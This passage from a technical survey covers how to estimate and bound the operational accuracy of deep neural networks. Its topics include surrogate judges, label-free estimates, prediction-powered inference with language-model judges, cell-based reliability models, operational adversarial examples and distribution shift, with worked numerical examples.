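An automatic judge may still be useful for deciding when people need to label inputs. *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2023) proposes a cycle called DAIC, in which a surrogate similar to ICOS checks every output while the network is in use. People label inputs only if the surrogate's accuracy estimate falls more than 5 points below the accuracy measured before release, or below a required minimum of 80 percent. DeepEST then selects 500 inputs for them to label. The labels provide a better accuracy estimate, and developers add the labelled inputs to the training data and retrain the network.

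In this small experiment, the researchers trained the first network on 1,000 digits, and each of eight cycles brought 1,000 new ones. The results are averages over five repetitions. From the fourth cycle on, the researchers swapped the correct labels of 2 and 7 in the operational data.

| Cycle | True accuracy | Surrogate's estimate | DeepEST's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86.0% | 82.5% | not needed |
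| 4 | 70.0% | 67.8% | 71.3% |
| 5 | 72.6% | 69.3% | 71.9% |
| 6 | 78.1% | 72.5% | 78.4% |
| 7 | 88.8% | 85.0% | not needed |
| 8 | 89.4% | 85.1% | not needed |

People labelled 1,500 digits, instead of the 4,000 needed to label 500 in every cycle. For the seventh cycle, the developers trained the network on those 1,500 alone. With SelfChecker as the judge, the true accuracy fell to about 70 percent and stayed there, but the estimate never dropped below 86 percent, so nobody was asked to label digits.

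The surrogate detected the swap because 2 and 7 came through different forms. In the experiments with ICOS, the researchers also swapped 6 and 8, which share a form, and all the automatic judges performed badly. An alarm based on such a judge cannot react to a change that the judge's rules do not cover. Labeling a few random inputs in every cycle, even with an automatic judge in place, helps protect against this. With the same 80 percent minimum, labeling 50 random inputs would have had a 92 percent chance of revealing the drop in the fourth cycle, but it would also have raised a false alarm in about 8 percent of normal cycles.

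### Estimates from the network's outputs

Other methods estimate only the overall accuracy, without judging individual outputs. The simplest uses the network's average confidence as the estimate. This works if the network is calibrated, meaning it is right on 90 percent of the inputs to which it gives a confidence of 0.9, and likewise at every other confidence level. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* that radar detectors tend to become overconfident when the background echoes change, so average confidence overestimates their accuracy.

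Average thresholded confidence, which Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, needs only the ranking of the inputs and one threshold:

1. Take labelled inputs from the original source that the network did not train on, and compute the share e that it mispredicts.
2. Compute a score for each of these inputs, such as the confidence or the negative entropy.
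3. Find the threshold t for which a share e of the scores lies below t.
4. Run the network on the unlabelled operational dataset. The share of scores below t is the estimated misprediction rate.

Suppose the supplier has 1,000 such scans and the network is wrong on 80. The 80 least confident outputs are the ones with confidence below 0.72, so t is 0.72. If 2,600 of the hospital's 20,000 scans fall below 0.72, the estimated misprediction rate is 13 percent and the estimated accuracy is 87 percent. The estimate is right as long as there are as many mispredictions above the threshold as correct outputs below it, so the scans below the threshold need not be the ones the network gets wrong.

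Garg and colleagues compared this method with average confidence and with the disagreement between two networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. On ImageNet images that differed naturally from the training data, its average error was 0.8 percentage points, compared with about 6 for each of the others. The errors were much larger when the new images showed kinds of animal missing from the training data but belonging to the same broad classes. On those images, the thresholded method was off by 11 points, disagreement by 24 and average confidence by 26.

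Disagreement between networks is a poor estimate of their error rate when they make the same mistakes. Suppose two networks classify inputs into two classes, and each is wrong on 10 percent of them. If they are always wrong together, they never disagree, and the estimated error rate is zero. If they are never wrong together, the estimate is 20 percent. The estimate is correct only if exactly half of each network's mistakes are shared. The problem remains with larger and better models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate language models are more likely to give the same wrong answer. Two models from different companies, with no known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

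### Why no label-free method works for every kind of drift

The unlabelled inputs do not determine the correct labels. Suppose half of the supplier's scans are malignant, and a bright spot appears on 90 percent of malignant scans and 30 percent of benign ones. The network calls a scan malignant whenever it has a spot. It is right on 75 percent of scans with a spot and 87.5 percent of those without, or 80 percent overall. We assume its confidence equals its accuracy in each case, so it is perfectly calibrated on the supplier's data.

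At the hospital, only 36 percent of scans have a spot. Two explanations fit this equally well:

- A spot means the same as before, but fewer patients have one. Then the accuracy is 0.36 × 0.75 + 0.64 × 0.875, or 83 percent.
- Tumours look the same as before, but only 10 percent of patients have one. Spots then appear on 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 36 percent of scans, and the accuracy is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7, or 72 percent.

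The scans, outputs and confidence values are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only these must give the same estimate. Average confidence gives 83 percent, which is 11 points too high if the second explanation is true. More generally, Garg and colleagues prove that even with complete knowledge of the original data and the new inputs, testers can identify the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if their assumptions about the drift determine the probability that each label is correct for a given input.

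*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that most methods assume these probabilities have not changed. Only the first explanation meets this assumption. Zang and colleagues instead assume that the mix of classes their radar detectors encounter is the same as in the training data. They treat the distance between a detector's output probabilities and that mix as a sign of error. Their method gave better estimates than earlier methods on a public radar dataset, but if targets became rarer, it would report errors even for a perfect detector.

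Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, trained classifiers for three conditions on each of three large collections of chest X-rays and tested them on all three. The accuracy estimates were off by 0.7 points on average for new images from the same collection and by 5 points for images from the others. The researchers then varied the share of patients with fluid around the lungs between 5 and 95 percent. All the estimation methods performed poorly, as the example with the spots would suggest. The hospital would have the same problem if its network was trained on a collection with many tumours.

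Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, try to reduce such errors with a tool called MOVAL, which adjusts the confidence separately for each predicted class and averages several methods. Over three classification tasks, its average error for accuracy was 3.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. Of the 197 changes they tested, 190 were artificial distortions of CIFAR images and seven were skin-lesion collections from other institutions. MOVAL's average error was much larger, at 15.8 points, for sensitivity, which is the share of each class that the network recognises (for the hospital, the share of tumours found).

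For a network that is right 90 percent of the time, labelling 23 randomly chosen cases also gives an average error of about 5 points, and labelling 60 gives about 3. Label-free methods therefore save little if somebody can diagnose a few dozen cases. Collecting more unlabelled scans does not remove an error that comes from a wrong assumption, and MOVAL's developers recommend checking a small labelled sample when the drift may be severe. Label-free methods make more sense for monitoring many systems continuously, where even a few dozen labels each time would cost too much.

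### Correcting automatic labels with human ones

Prediction-powered inference uses automatic labels without trusting them. Suppose the hospital has a second diagnostic model. Let fᵢ be 1 if this model agrees with the network on scan i and 0 otherwise, so fᵢ is an automatic guess at H(xᵢ). The hospital computes f for all N scans and has doctors confirm the diagnosis for n random ones. The estimate is the automatic mean plus the average human correction:

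θ̂ = (1/N) × Σ fᵢ + (1/n) × Σ [H(xᵢ) − fᵢ],

where the first sum covers all N scans and the second the n scans with a confirmed diagnosis.

To see that it is unbiased, write f_N for the automatic mean over the whole dataset. Over repeated random samples, the average of H is θ_N and the average of f is f_N, so the expected value of the estimate is

f_N + (θ_N − f_N) = θ_N.

This holds however bad the second model is. Its quality affects only the variance, because f_N is a fixed number and all the sampling error comes from the correction. If n is much smaller than N, the variance is about Var(H − f)/n, where

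Var(H − f) = Var(H) + Var(f) − 2Cov(H, f).

Human labels alone have a variance of Var(H)/n. The automatic labels therefore help only if 2Cov(H, f) is larger than Var(f).

Suppose the second model agrees with the network on 85 percent of the 20,000 scans, and the 200 confirmed diagnoses turn out as follows:

| | Second model agrees with the network | Second model disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Network right | 168 | 12 |
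| Network wrong | 4 | 16 |

The network is right on 180 of the 200 scans, and the second model agrees with it on 172. The average correction is (180 − 172)/200, or 4 percentage points, so the estimate is 85 + 4 = 89 percent. The variance of H − f is 16/200 − 0.04², or 0.078, compared with 0.090 for H.

Testers can improve the estimate by multiplying f by a weight λ in both sums, as in the active testing method of Ashouritaklimi and colleagues. The best λ is Cov(H, f)/Var(f), which is 0.55 here.

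| Method | Estimate | Margin of error | Random labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 human labels alone | 90.0% | ±4.2 points | 200 |
| Automatic labels with λ = 1 | 89.0% | ±3.9 points | 230 |
| Automatic labels with λ = 0.55 | 89.5% | ±3.2 points | 334 |

The second model's guesses are right for 92 percent of these scans, yet without tuning they save only about 30 labels. As the network improves, the guesses must be more accurate to save any labels. For a network that is 98 percent accurate, Var(H) is 0.0196, so with λ = 1 the guesses must be wrong on fewer than about 2 percent of scans. If they were wrong on 5 percent, the hospital would need about two and a half times as many human labels as it would without them.

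Tuning protects against this, but testers have to estimate the best λ from the same scarce labels. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that with normally distributed data, tuning beats using human labels alone only if the correlation between human and automatic labels is above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. This threshold is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.07 for 200. They also found that using all the labels to estimate both λ and accuracy biases the accuracy estimate and tends to make its intervals too narrow. Testers can avoid this by splitting the labels in half, estimating λ on each half for use on the other, and averaging the two results. Rare failures cause another problem. If all 200 outputs in the sample are correct, the estimated covariance is zero, so λ is zero and the accuracy estimate is 100 percent, whatever the second model found in the other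 19,800 scans.

Survey statisticians have used such estimators for decades. Mani and colleagues note that the untuned version is the difference estimator from survey statistics, and the tuned version is the generalized regression estimator, which dates from 1976.

### Language models as judges

Developers now often have one language model grade the answers of another, because people can't check them all. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, a large set of answers that only the model has graded and a small one that people have graded as well. This is the arrangement that prediction-powered inference requires. The alternative is to estimate q₁ and q₀ from the small set and solve the earlier equation for the accuracy:

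θ̂ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The correction for doctors' errors, in the section on random sampling, is the special case where q₀ = q₁. The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The correction multiplies any error in p by 1/J, so it is unreliable when the judge is poor.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured J on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions with known answers. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions, and two larger ones graded them. In mathematics, the better judge had a J of 0.64 for Gemma's answers and 0.67 for Qwen's. In biology, the other judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, with an interval that included zero. When J is 0.09, an error of one percentage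 point in the share of answers the judge passes becomes an error of about 11 points in the estimated accuracy.

Measuring q₀ and q₁ on one model's answers and reusing them for another's saves labels, but Fiedler found a case in which this made the more accurate model appear worse, with an interval that excluded the true value. In simulations where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction was worse than no correction. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model kept interval coverage close to nominal.

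The correction is valid only if the human-labelled inputs come from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones. After drift, such as a change in patients or scanners, last year's diagnoses cannot correct this year's automatic labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) therefore combines automatic labels with a small number of new true ones while a model is in use. If testers choose the inputs for human labelling with unequal probabilities, they must also weight the corrections, as they weight the outcomes in SUPS or DeepEST.

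## Building a reliability estimate from small regions of the input space

Testers can also use a human label for more than one test by assuming it holds for every input very close to the labelled one. If a doctor has confirmed by biopsy that a scan is benign, the same scan with slightly more noise should be benign too. The hospital could then test the network on thousands of noisy versions without another biopsy. Zhao and colleagues built a reliability model on this idea, and Dong and colleagues extended it to images and to whole systems such as robots.

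The model divides the input space into m small cells. If p_i is the probability that an input in use falls into cell i, and φ_i is the share of inputs in that cell that the network gets wrong, then

pmi = p₁φ₁ + … + p_mφ_m.

The probability of misclassification per input (pmi) is the same as the failure probability φ, so operational accuracy is 1 − pmi. The formula has the same form as the one for situations such as rain at night, but cells are far smaller than situations, and a computer can mark them out without a person describing them.

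### One label for a whole cell

A network is robust around an input if small changes to the input leave the output the same. Robustness does not measure accuracy, since a network that labels every input "dog" is perfectly robust. A measure in *DEM* (2024), a method for certifying the outputs of networks in aerospace, has the same limitation. The measure covers large regions instead of the surroundings of one input, but it compares the network's confidence on neighbouring inputs without using the correct label. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, need the correct label for every cell.

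They get it by assuming r-separation, which means that inputs with different correct labels are always at least 2r apart. The distance between two images is the largest difference in any single pixel. Yang and colleagues had observed such gaps in real image datasets, where r was three to seven times the size of the changes that robustness researchers usually study. If a cell is small enough compared with r, all the inputs in it must have the same correct label.

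Zhao and colleagues believe that some such distance exists for any real classification problem whose inputs have a physical meaning. The hospital is a counterexample, because the correct diagnosis comes from a biopsy and two nearly identical scans can have different biopsy results. Even where the assumption is true, testers have to estimate r from their data, and a single wrong label on one of two near-duplicates can make the estimate almost zero. More data can only shrink the distance between the closest pair with different labels or leave it unchanged, so Zhao and colleagues recommend updating r and redrawing the cells as labelled data accumulate.

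### From cells to a confidence bound

Zhao and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on the Siemens challenge, with its square of red and green traffic lights. It has five steps:

1. Choose the cell size. The closest points with different labels gave an estimate of 0.004013 for r, so they made the 250 by 250 cells 0.004 wide.
2. Estimate each p_i from a density fitted to the data.
3. Give each cell a label. A cell that contains labelled points takes their label. If the labels conflict, the model counts the whole cell as misclassified. An empty cell takes the label that the network itself gives most often to random points in it.
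4. Draw random points in each cell, run the network on them, and use the share of wrong outputs as the estimate of φ_i. This treats inputs as evenly spread within a cell.
5. Combine the estimates.

If all the estimates are independent, the variance of the total is the sum over the cells of

φ̂_i² Var(p̂_i) + p̂_i² Var(φ̂_i) + Var(p̂_i) Var(φ̂_i).

If testers assume the total is normally distributed, they can be 97.5 percent confident that the pmi is no higher than the estimate plus 1.96 times the square root of this variance.

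Suppose there are only three cells, testers run 1,000 points in each, and each cell's probability has a standard error of 0.03.

| Cell | Probability | Wrong outputs in 1,000 | Contribution to pmi | Contribution to variance (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 | 0.10% | 0.50 |
| B | 0.3 | 10 | 0.30% | 0.99 |
| C | 0.2 | 50 | 1.00% | 4.19 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 1.40% | 5.69 |

The standard error is 0.24 percentage points, so the upper bound is about 1.87 percent. More than half of cell C's variance comes from uncertainty about how often inputs fall into it. Running the network on more points in C can't reduce that part, but collecting more operational data can.

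The labels matter much more than the sampling error. Suppose cell C is empty, so its label comes from the network's own majority vote, and that vote is wrong. The network is then wrong on 95 percent of the cell instead of 5 percent, and the pmi is 19.4 percent, about ten times the upper bound. Zhao and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the network does better than guessing in every cell. They concede that the assumption is strong if the network fails badly in some regions, and suggest paying people to label inputs there, though testers would first have to find those regions.

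### Results for small and large inputs

Zhao and colleagues applied the model to the traffic lights, to two other sets of artificial points in a square, and in a simplified form to images:

| Data | Cells tested | Seconds per cell | Test error | Average error rate of a cell | Estimated pmi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 62,500 | 0.04 | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse points | 62,500 | 0.03 | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
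| Dense points | 250,000 | 0.04 | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 170,000 | 0.43 | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 23,000 | 6.74 | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

Processing one cell at a time takes about 42 minutes for the traffic lights, 20 hours for MNIST and 43 hours for CIFAR-10. For the traffic lights, the pmi is higher than the average error rate of a cell because the network makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between red and green, where inputs are also common.

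The model's figures for the artificial points, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that these networks are robust, may be too low. The model assumes that the data are a random sample from the operational profile. If that is also true of the test data, the test error is already an unbiased estimate of the pmi, and for the sparse points it is almost ten times the model's figure. Chance could explain this gap only if the test set was very small. The way cells get their labels is a more likely explanation. If the labelled points are the training points, as they seem to be, labelled cells lie exactly where the network has learned the right answer, and in empty cells the network's own predictions help decide the labels they are checked against. The gap is smallest for the dense points, where fewer cells should depend on the vote.

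The confidence bound does not reflect this. For the traffic lights it is 0.4899 percent, barely above the estimate of 0.4891 percent. (The published variance, 0.000004, fits this bound only if it is really the standard deviation.) The bound is so tight because the model treats the errors in different cells as independent, so they almost cancel out over 62,500 cells. But the density's bandwidth is 50 times the width of a cell, so the same data points determine the probabilities of thousands of neighbouring cells, and those probabilities will tend to be too high or too low together. Zhao and colleagues admit that independence is hard to justify and keep the assumption mainly because it makes the mathematics manageable.

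The bound is also tight because some cells have no observed errors. If all 1,000 random points in a cell are classified correctly, the variance formula gives zero, although an error rate of up to 0.3 percent is still compatible with that result. *Towards Precise Observations of Neural Model Robustness in Classification* (Mu and Lim, 2024) warns that approximate methods can miss altered inputs that fool a network and so overestimate its robustness. It uses an exact binomial test, which avoids the false certainty within a cell but doesn't account for wrong labels or dependence between cells.

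### Too many cells

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If testers divided the range of each pixel in an MNIST image in two, they would have 2^784 cells, or about 10^236, almost all of them empty.

For images, Zhao and colleagues therefore estimated the profile in the latent space of an autoencoder. They divided this space into cells and tested only the most probable ones, running the network on slightly altered images from each. They suggest testing enough cells to cover, say, 99 percent of the probability, and assuming either the average error rate or the worst case for the rest. Under the worst-case assumption, the estimated pmi can't be lower than 1 percent, however good the network is. The latent space makes the profile easier to estimate, but it doesn't reduce the number of possible pixel changes that testers have to explore around each image.

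Errors from such changes can be very rare, so plain random sampling would need an enormous number of runs. The papers use adaptive multilevel splitting, which reaches a rare event in stages. It generates random changes, keeps the 10% that come closest to causing an error, creates new variations of those, and repeats. If each stage has a probability of 0.1, six stages reach a one-in-a-million event. With 1,000 runs per stage, that takes thousands of runs instead of millions. Dong and colleagues used this method to estimate an error probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ around one MNIST image.

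That number applies to changes spread evenly over the cell, which for an image means independent noise in every pixel. Real changes, for example in lighting, affect many pixels together, so the tiny probability is little help in predicting how the network will perform in a darker room. Dong and colleagues accept that the distribution within a cell should ideally reflect such natural variation.

Testers can also use formal verification to prove that the network gives the same label throughout a region, then count the rest of the cell as misclassified. In two dimensions, a proven square nine tenths as wide as the cell covers 81 percent of it. In 784 dimensions, a proven hypercube of the same relative width covers only about 10⁻³⁶ of the cell, so the cautious estimate of the cell's misclassification rate is practically 100 percent.

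### Sampling regions around real images

Instead of taking the most probable cells, Dong and colleagues draw k images at random from the dataset, with replacement. They compress each image and rebuild it with the autoencoder, which leaves a clean version without fine detail, and estimate the network's error rate φ̂_i on small changes around it. With w_i as the density of the profile at image i, the estimate is

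pmi = (w₁φ̂₁ + … + w_kφ̂_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k).

They compared ordinary networks with networks trained on images altered to fool them, a method called adversarial training. They sampled 70,000 regions for MNIST and 25,000 for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Test error | Estimated pmi |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8.54% | 31.5% |
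| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.28% | 9.7% |

The ordinary MNIST network has the same training and test errors as the one in the earlier paper, but the estimated pmi there was 3.7 percent, 77 times as high. The estimate is not yet usable as a failure rate because it changes this much with how testers choose and weight the regions.

Part of the reason may be that the weights count frequency twice. A random draw from an operational dataset already picks common kinds of image more often, and multiplying by the density favours them again. Suppose 90 percent of images are of a common kind, 10 percent are of an unusual kind, and both occupy equally large regions of the latent space. The weighted average then gives the unusual images a share of 0.1²/(0.9² + 0.1²), or 1.2 percent. If the network is wrong on 20 percent of the unusual images and none of the common ones, the true pmi is 2 percent,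 but the estimate is 0.24 percent. If the data follow the profile, the unweighted average would be correct. Dong and colleagues also calculated the unweighted average for MNIST, which was much higher than the weighted one and higher than the test error.

On CIFAR-10 the two measures rank the networks in opposite order. The adversarially trained network has less than a third of the ordinary network's pmi but makes almost twice as many mistakes on unaltered images. A buyer whose cameras produce images like those in the test set should prefer the ordinary network. The pmi would be the better guide only if the noise in the cells resembled the noise in use.

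Dong and colleagues also tried the model on robots. In a simulated water tank, an underwater vehicle followed a route, inspected objects such as pipes and oil barrels, and returned to a docking cage. Its network recognised six kinds of object, and the autoencoder compressed each image from 196,608 values to 8. Adversarial training lowered the estimated pmi, but it also lowered the network's average precision on test images, a score that combines missed objects and false alarms, from 0.92 to 0.85. For the docking cage, the score fell from 0.91 to 0.71.

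On a real wheeled robot that recognised five traffic signs, adversarial training reduced the score from 0.99 to 0.80, and the score for the one-way sign fell to 0.52. Dong and colleagues concluded from this experiment that the loss of ordinary accuracy could outweigh the gain in robustness. They think of reliability as roughly the product of accuracy and robustness, so a training method that improves one but worsens the other can raise or lower reliability.

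The model is easier to apply when inputs have few dimensions. Dong and colleagues tested it on CORONET, a decision-support tool that uses 11 inputs to predict how severe COVID-19 will be in patients with cancer. Their estimates agreed with those from 100,000 plain random samples, and the method found rare errors more easily when the changes to the inputs were tiny. CORONET is a decision tree rather than a neural network, but the model still applies because it only requires running the classifier.

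### From a safety target to a requirement on the network

A buyer also needs to know how low the pmi has to be. Dong and colleagues derive this from the safety of the whole system, using what they call an assurance framework. The result is a safety case, a structured argument in which evidence supports each claim and every assumption is stated as a claim that needs its own support.

The analysis begins with a hazard and operability study, a method from the chemical industry. A team of experts examines each part of the system, and each flow of data between parts, using guide words such as "too late", "no value" and "wrong value". For the underwater vehicle, a misclassification could send a wrong value from object recognition to path planning, which could lead to erratic navigation, a collision or a failed inspection. Possible countermeasures include acoustic guidance and keeping the greatest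 safe distance whenever the network is uncertain.

The team then arranges these causes and consequences into a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of failures lead to an accident. Suppose the vehicle may come too close to an object in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters. This happens if the steering fails, or if the network misclassifies the object and a backup sonar misses it too. If the steering fails 2 times in 100,000, that leaves 8 in 100,000 for the other branch. With a sonar that misses 1 object in 100, the network's pmi can be at most

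0.00008 / 0.01 = 0.8 percent.

This calculation assumes that the two failures are independent. If the sonar misses 10 percent of the objects that the network misclassifies, for example because small objects are hard for both, the limit falls to 0.08 percent. If the network can't meet the requirement, engineers can retrain it, improve another component or change the design, and then repeat the analysis.

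The figure of 1 in 10,000 also needs a justification, and existing rules offer several principles for choosing one. UK law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and makers of new medical devices in the United States must show that their devices are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Dong and colleagues favour comparison with people, which for the underwater vehicle would mean human divers and operators of remote-controlled robots. They found that data on how often these people have accidents may not exist, and they urge the industry to start collecting it.

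The requirement must also define what counts as an input and an error. Dong and colleagues count only misclassifications that affect safety, and only the image in which an object first appears, because later frames of the same object would not be independent tests. A vision system must also locate each object, detect it in time and keep track of it. The framework includes a place for claims about these tasks, but Dong and colleagues developed only the claim about classification. The framework seems to be the more durable part of their work, because engineers can put any estimate of the pmi into the fault tree, including one from a labelled random sample.

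### Operational adversarial examples

Searching for errors near known inputs can also help developers improve a network. Most methods for finding adversarial examples ignore how likely those inputs are to occur in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) compare this, in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, to spending a testing budget on the kind of software bug that users would encounter once in 5,000 years.

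They propose looking for operational adversarial examples, those with a relatively high chance of occurring in use. Such an example must look realistic, but even a lifelike picture of a snowed-in road is of little use for testing a car in a city where it never snows. The definition covers changes that arise naturally and leaves out deliberate attacks, because an attacker's behaviour is hard to describe with a probability distribution.

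In the proposed procedure, developers first estimate the operational profile. They then choose starting images that are common in use and likely to be near an error, search around them for realistic variations that the network gets wrong, retrain the network on those variations, and assess its reliability. They repeat everything after the first step until the network is reliable enough.

In *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) put much of this into practice. They fitted a density to compressed training images and multiplied each image's density by a score for how easily small changes might make the network misclassify it. For each of the images with the highest products, a genetic algorithm created 1,000 altered versions, then repeatedly combined and mutated the most promising ones. It first favoured any change that caused an error.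 Once most versions did so, it also favoured changes that were harder to see. All changes stayed within the distance r, so the original label should still be correct.

On MNIST, the algorithm found errors around 68 percent of the chosen starting images, compared with 21 percent of random ones. The chosen images also had almost nine times the average density of random ones. Images chosen by DeepGini or the surprise measure DSA, two methods for finding likely mispredictions, had about half the density of random ones. Ordinary searches for mispredictions therefore tend to lead testers towards unusual images.

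Huang and colleagues also compared their method with two other kinds of distribution-aware testing. One kind searches for errors but screens out images that look unlike the training data. The other generates new images directly from the latent space. The results for MNIST, where changes of more than 0.1 may alter the correct label, were:

| Method | Density at the starting image | Errors that passed a validity check | Average size of change |
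|---|---|---|---|
| Screening out unusual images | 0.0018 | 22.5% | 0.92 |
| Generating from the latent space | 0.0032 | 98.5% | 0.56 |
| Huang and colleagues | 0.0292 | 99.3% | 0.08 |

Images from the latent space nearly always passed the check, but some were hard for a person to read. One began as a 7 and ended up looking like a 1, so a network that classified it as a 1 may have been right. Keeping the changes small avoids this problem but takes more computing time. On MNIST, the search took 204 seconds. A standard attack that uses the network's gradients took 0.03 seconds and found errors around more of the same starting images, though its changes were easier to see.

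Huang and colleagues report that networks retrained on the errors their method found were more robust overall than networks retrained on errors found by other methods. But their measure of overall robustness weights regions by the same kind of density that guided their search for errors, which favours their method.

Inputs from a high-density region can also be rare in use, because the region may be small. Under a bell curve in eight dimensions, the number used for MNIST, the density is highest at the centre, but only about 0.2 percent of inputs lie within one standard deviation of it. Most inputs are further out, where the density is lower but there is far more space. Developers who test only around the densest images could therefore miss most of the errors that occur in use. They could avoid this by drawing the starting images at random from an operational dataset, with a higher probability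 for vulnerable ones.

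## When the operational profile is wrong or changes

All the estimates so far describe the profile from which testers drew their sample, and actual use can differ from it. Take again the network that is right on 99 percent of high-confidence inputs and 60 percent of low-confidence ones, for an accuracy of 95.1 percent. If low-confidence inputs rise from 10 to 30 percent of use and the error rates within the two groups stay the same, the accuracy becomes

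0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 87.3 percent.

A small sampling error does not prevent this. With 10,000 labels from the old profile, the margin of error would be only ±0.4 percentage points, but the estimate would be 7.8 points too high.

### Three kinds of drift

In this example, only the mix of inputs changes. This could happen if the hospital opened a clinic for high-risk patients and difficult scans became more common. Testers can detect such a change without labels by running the network on the new scans and counting how many get low confidence.

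Drift can also bring new kinds of input, such as scans from a machine the hospital did not own when it collected its dataset. High surprise or reconstruction error may reveal these inputs without labels, but some unfamiliar scans produce ordinary neuron activity and high confidence. Even when testers notice the new scans, they don't know how often the network is wrong on them.

Finally, the correct answer for the same input can change. If pathologists adopt a stricter definition of malignancy, the scans, outputs and confidence values stay the same, so testers can detect that the network is now wrong more often only by using new labels. A profile or a set of labels can also have any of these three faults from the start.

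Zhang and colleagues use two standard terms for changes in the inputs. In covariate shift, some inputs become more common, but each input keeps the same probability of each label. In label shift, some classes become more common, but the inputs within each class look the same as before. In the section on automatic labels, the two explanations for the missing bright spots were a covariate shift and a label shift, which could not be distinguished using unlabelled scans.

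One of the networks that Zhang and colleagues studied detects malicious Android apps. Its accuracy was 99.23 percent on apps from 2017 and 96.33 percent on a set in which half the apps were from 2018, which implies about 93.4 percent on the 2018 apps alone. Malware was rare in the original data. When they made it much more common, accuracy fell only to 97.84 percent, but the failure rate nearly tripled, from 0.8 to 2.2 percent.

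### How far accuracy can move

If the network's correctness on each input stays the same, the distance between two profiles limits how much its accuracy can differ between them. Let P(x) and Q(x) be the probabilities of input x under the old and new profiles. Then

θ_P − θ_Q = Σ [P(x) − Q(x)] × H(x).

This difference is largest if the network is right on exactly those inputs that have become less common. It then equals the sum of all the positive values of P(x) − Q(x). Both profiles add up to 1, so the positive and negative differences cancel, and the positive ones make up half of the total absolute difference. That half is the total variation distance:

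TV(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

The same argument with P and Q exchanged limits the change in the other direction, so

|θ_P − θ_Q| ≤ TV(P, Q).

In the example, the shares of the two groups change from 90 and 10 percent to 70 and 30. If the mix within each group stays the same, testers can apply the formula to the groups and get a distance of 0.2. Accuracy can therefore change by at most 20 points, and the actual change is 7.8. The bound is larger because it also covers a network that is always right in one group and always wrong in the other. Testers who know that the accuracies of both groups lie between 60 and 99 percent can multiply the distance by the width of that range, 0.39, to get a bound of 7.8 points, which equals the actual change.

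For individual images, the bound is often useless. When Li and colleagues reduced the resolution of the ImageNet photographs, hardly any new image can have been identical to an old one, so the distance was practically 1. At that distance the bound allows any change in accuracy. The measured accuracy of VGG-19 fell by 9.4 points.

The total variation (TV) distance is also hard to estimate. Two sets of 20,000 scans from the same scanner will have no scan in common, so comparing their frequencies directly gives a distance of 1 even though the true distance is zero. Testers can instead train a classifier to tell old scans from new ones. With equal numbers of both, the best possible classifier is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, so a classifier that is right 80 percent of the time on fresh scans indicates a distance of at least about 0.6. This lower limit can't support a guarantee about accuracy,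 which needs an upper limit on the distance.

For rare failures, a ratio is more useful than a difference. If no group becomes more than S times as common, no group's contribution to the failure rate can grow by more than a factor of S, so the new failure rate is at most S times the old one. In the example, S is 3, so the failure rate can rise from 4.9 percent to at most 14.7 percent. It rises to 12.7 percent.

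Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, apply this ratio to tests without a failure. They are concerned with systems that shut down a nuclear reactor in an emergency and must respond to several classes of event. If n_i tests cover class i, and p_i is its share of events in use, then with confidence 1 − α the failure probability is at most

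max(p_i/n_i) × ln(1/α).

In their example, 3,000 tests cover five classes, with only six for the rarest class. If the classes are as common in use as in the tests, the 95 percent limit is 0.1 percent. If the rarest class instead makes up 10.2 percent of use, 51 times its share of the tests, the limit rises to 5.1 percent, as if testers had run only 59 tests in total.

Extra tests can guard against this. If no class's share can rise by more than 10 percentage points, 300 more tests in the rarest class keep the limit at about 0.23 percent. Adding 300 tests to every class would keep it at 0.1 percent. This is practical for a reactor, because the correct response to every simulated emergency is to shut down, but the hospital would struggle to do 300 more biopsies for each kind of scan.

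For ordinary programs, Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, adjusts a reliability bound according to how often each part of the code runs under the new profile, and in some cases obtains a bound that holds for any profile. This method is little help with a typical image classifier, which runs the same code for every image.

### Reusing old labels with new weights

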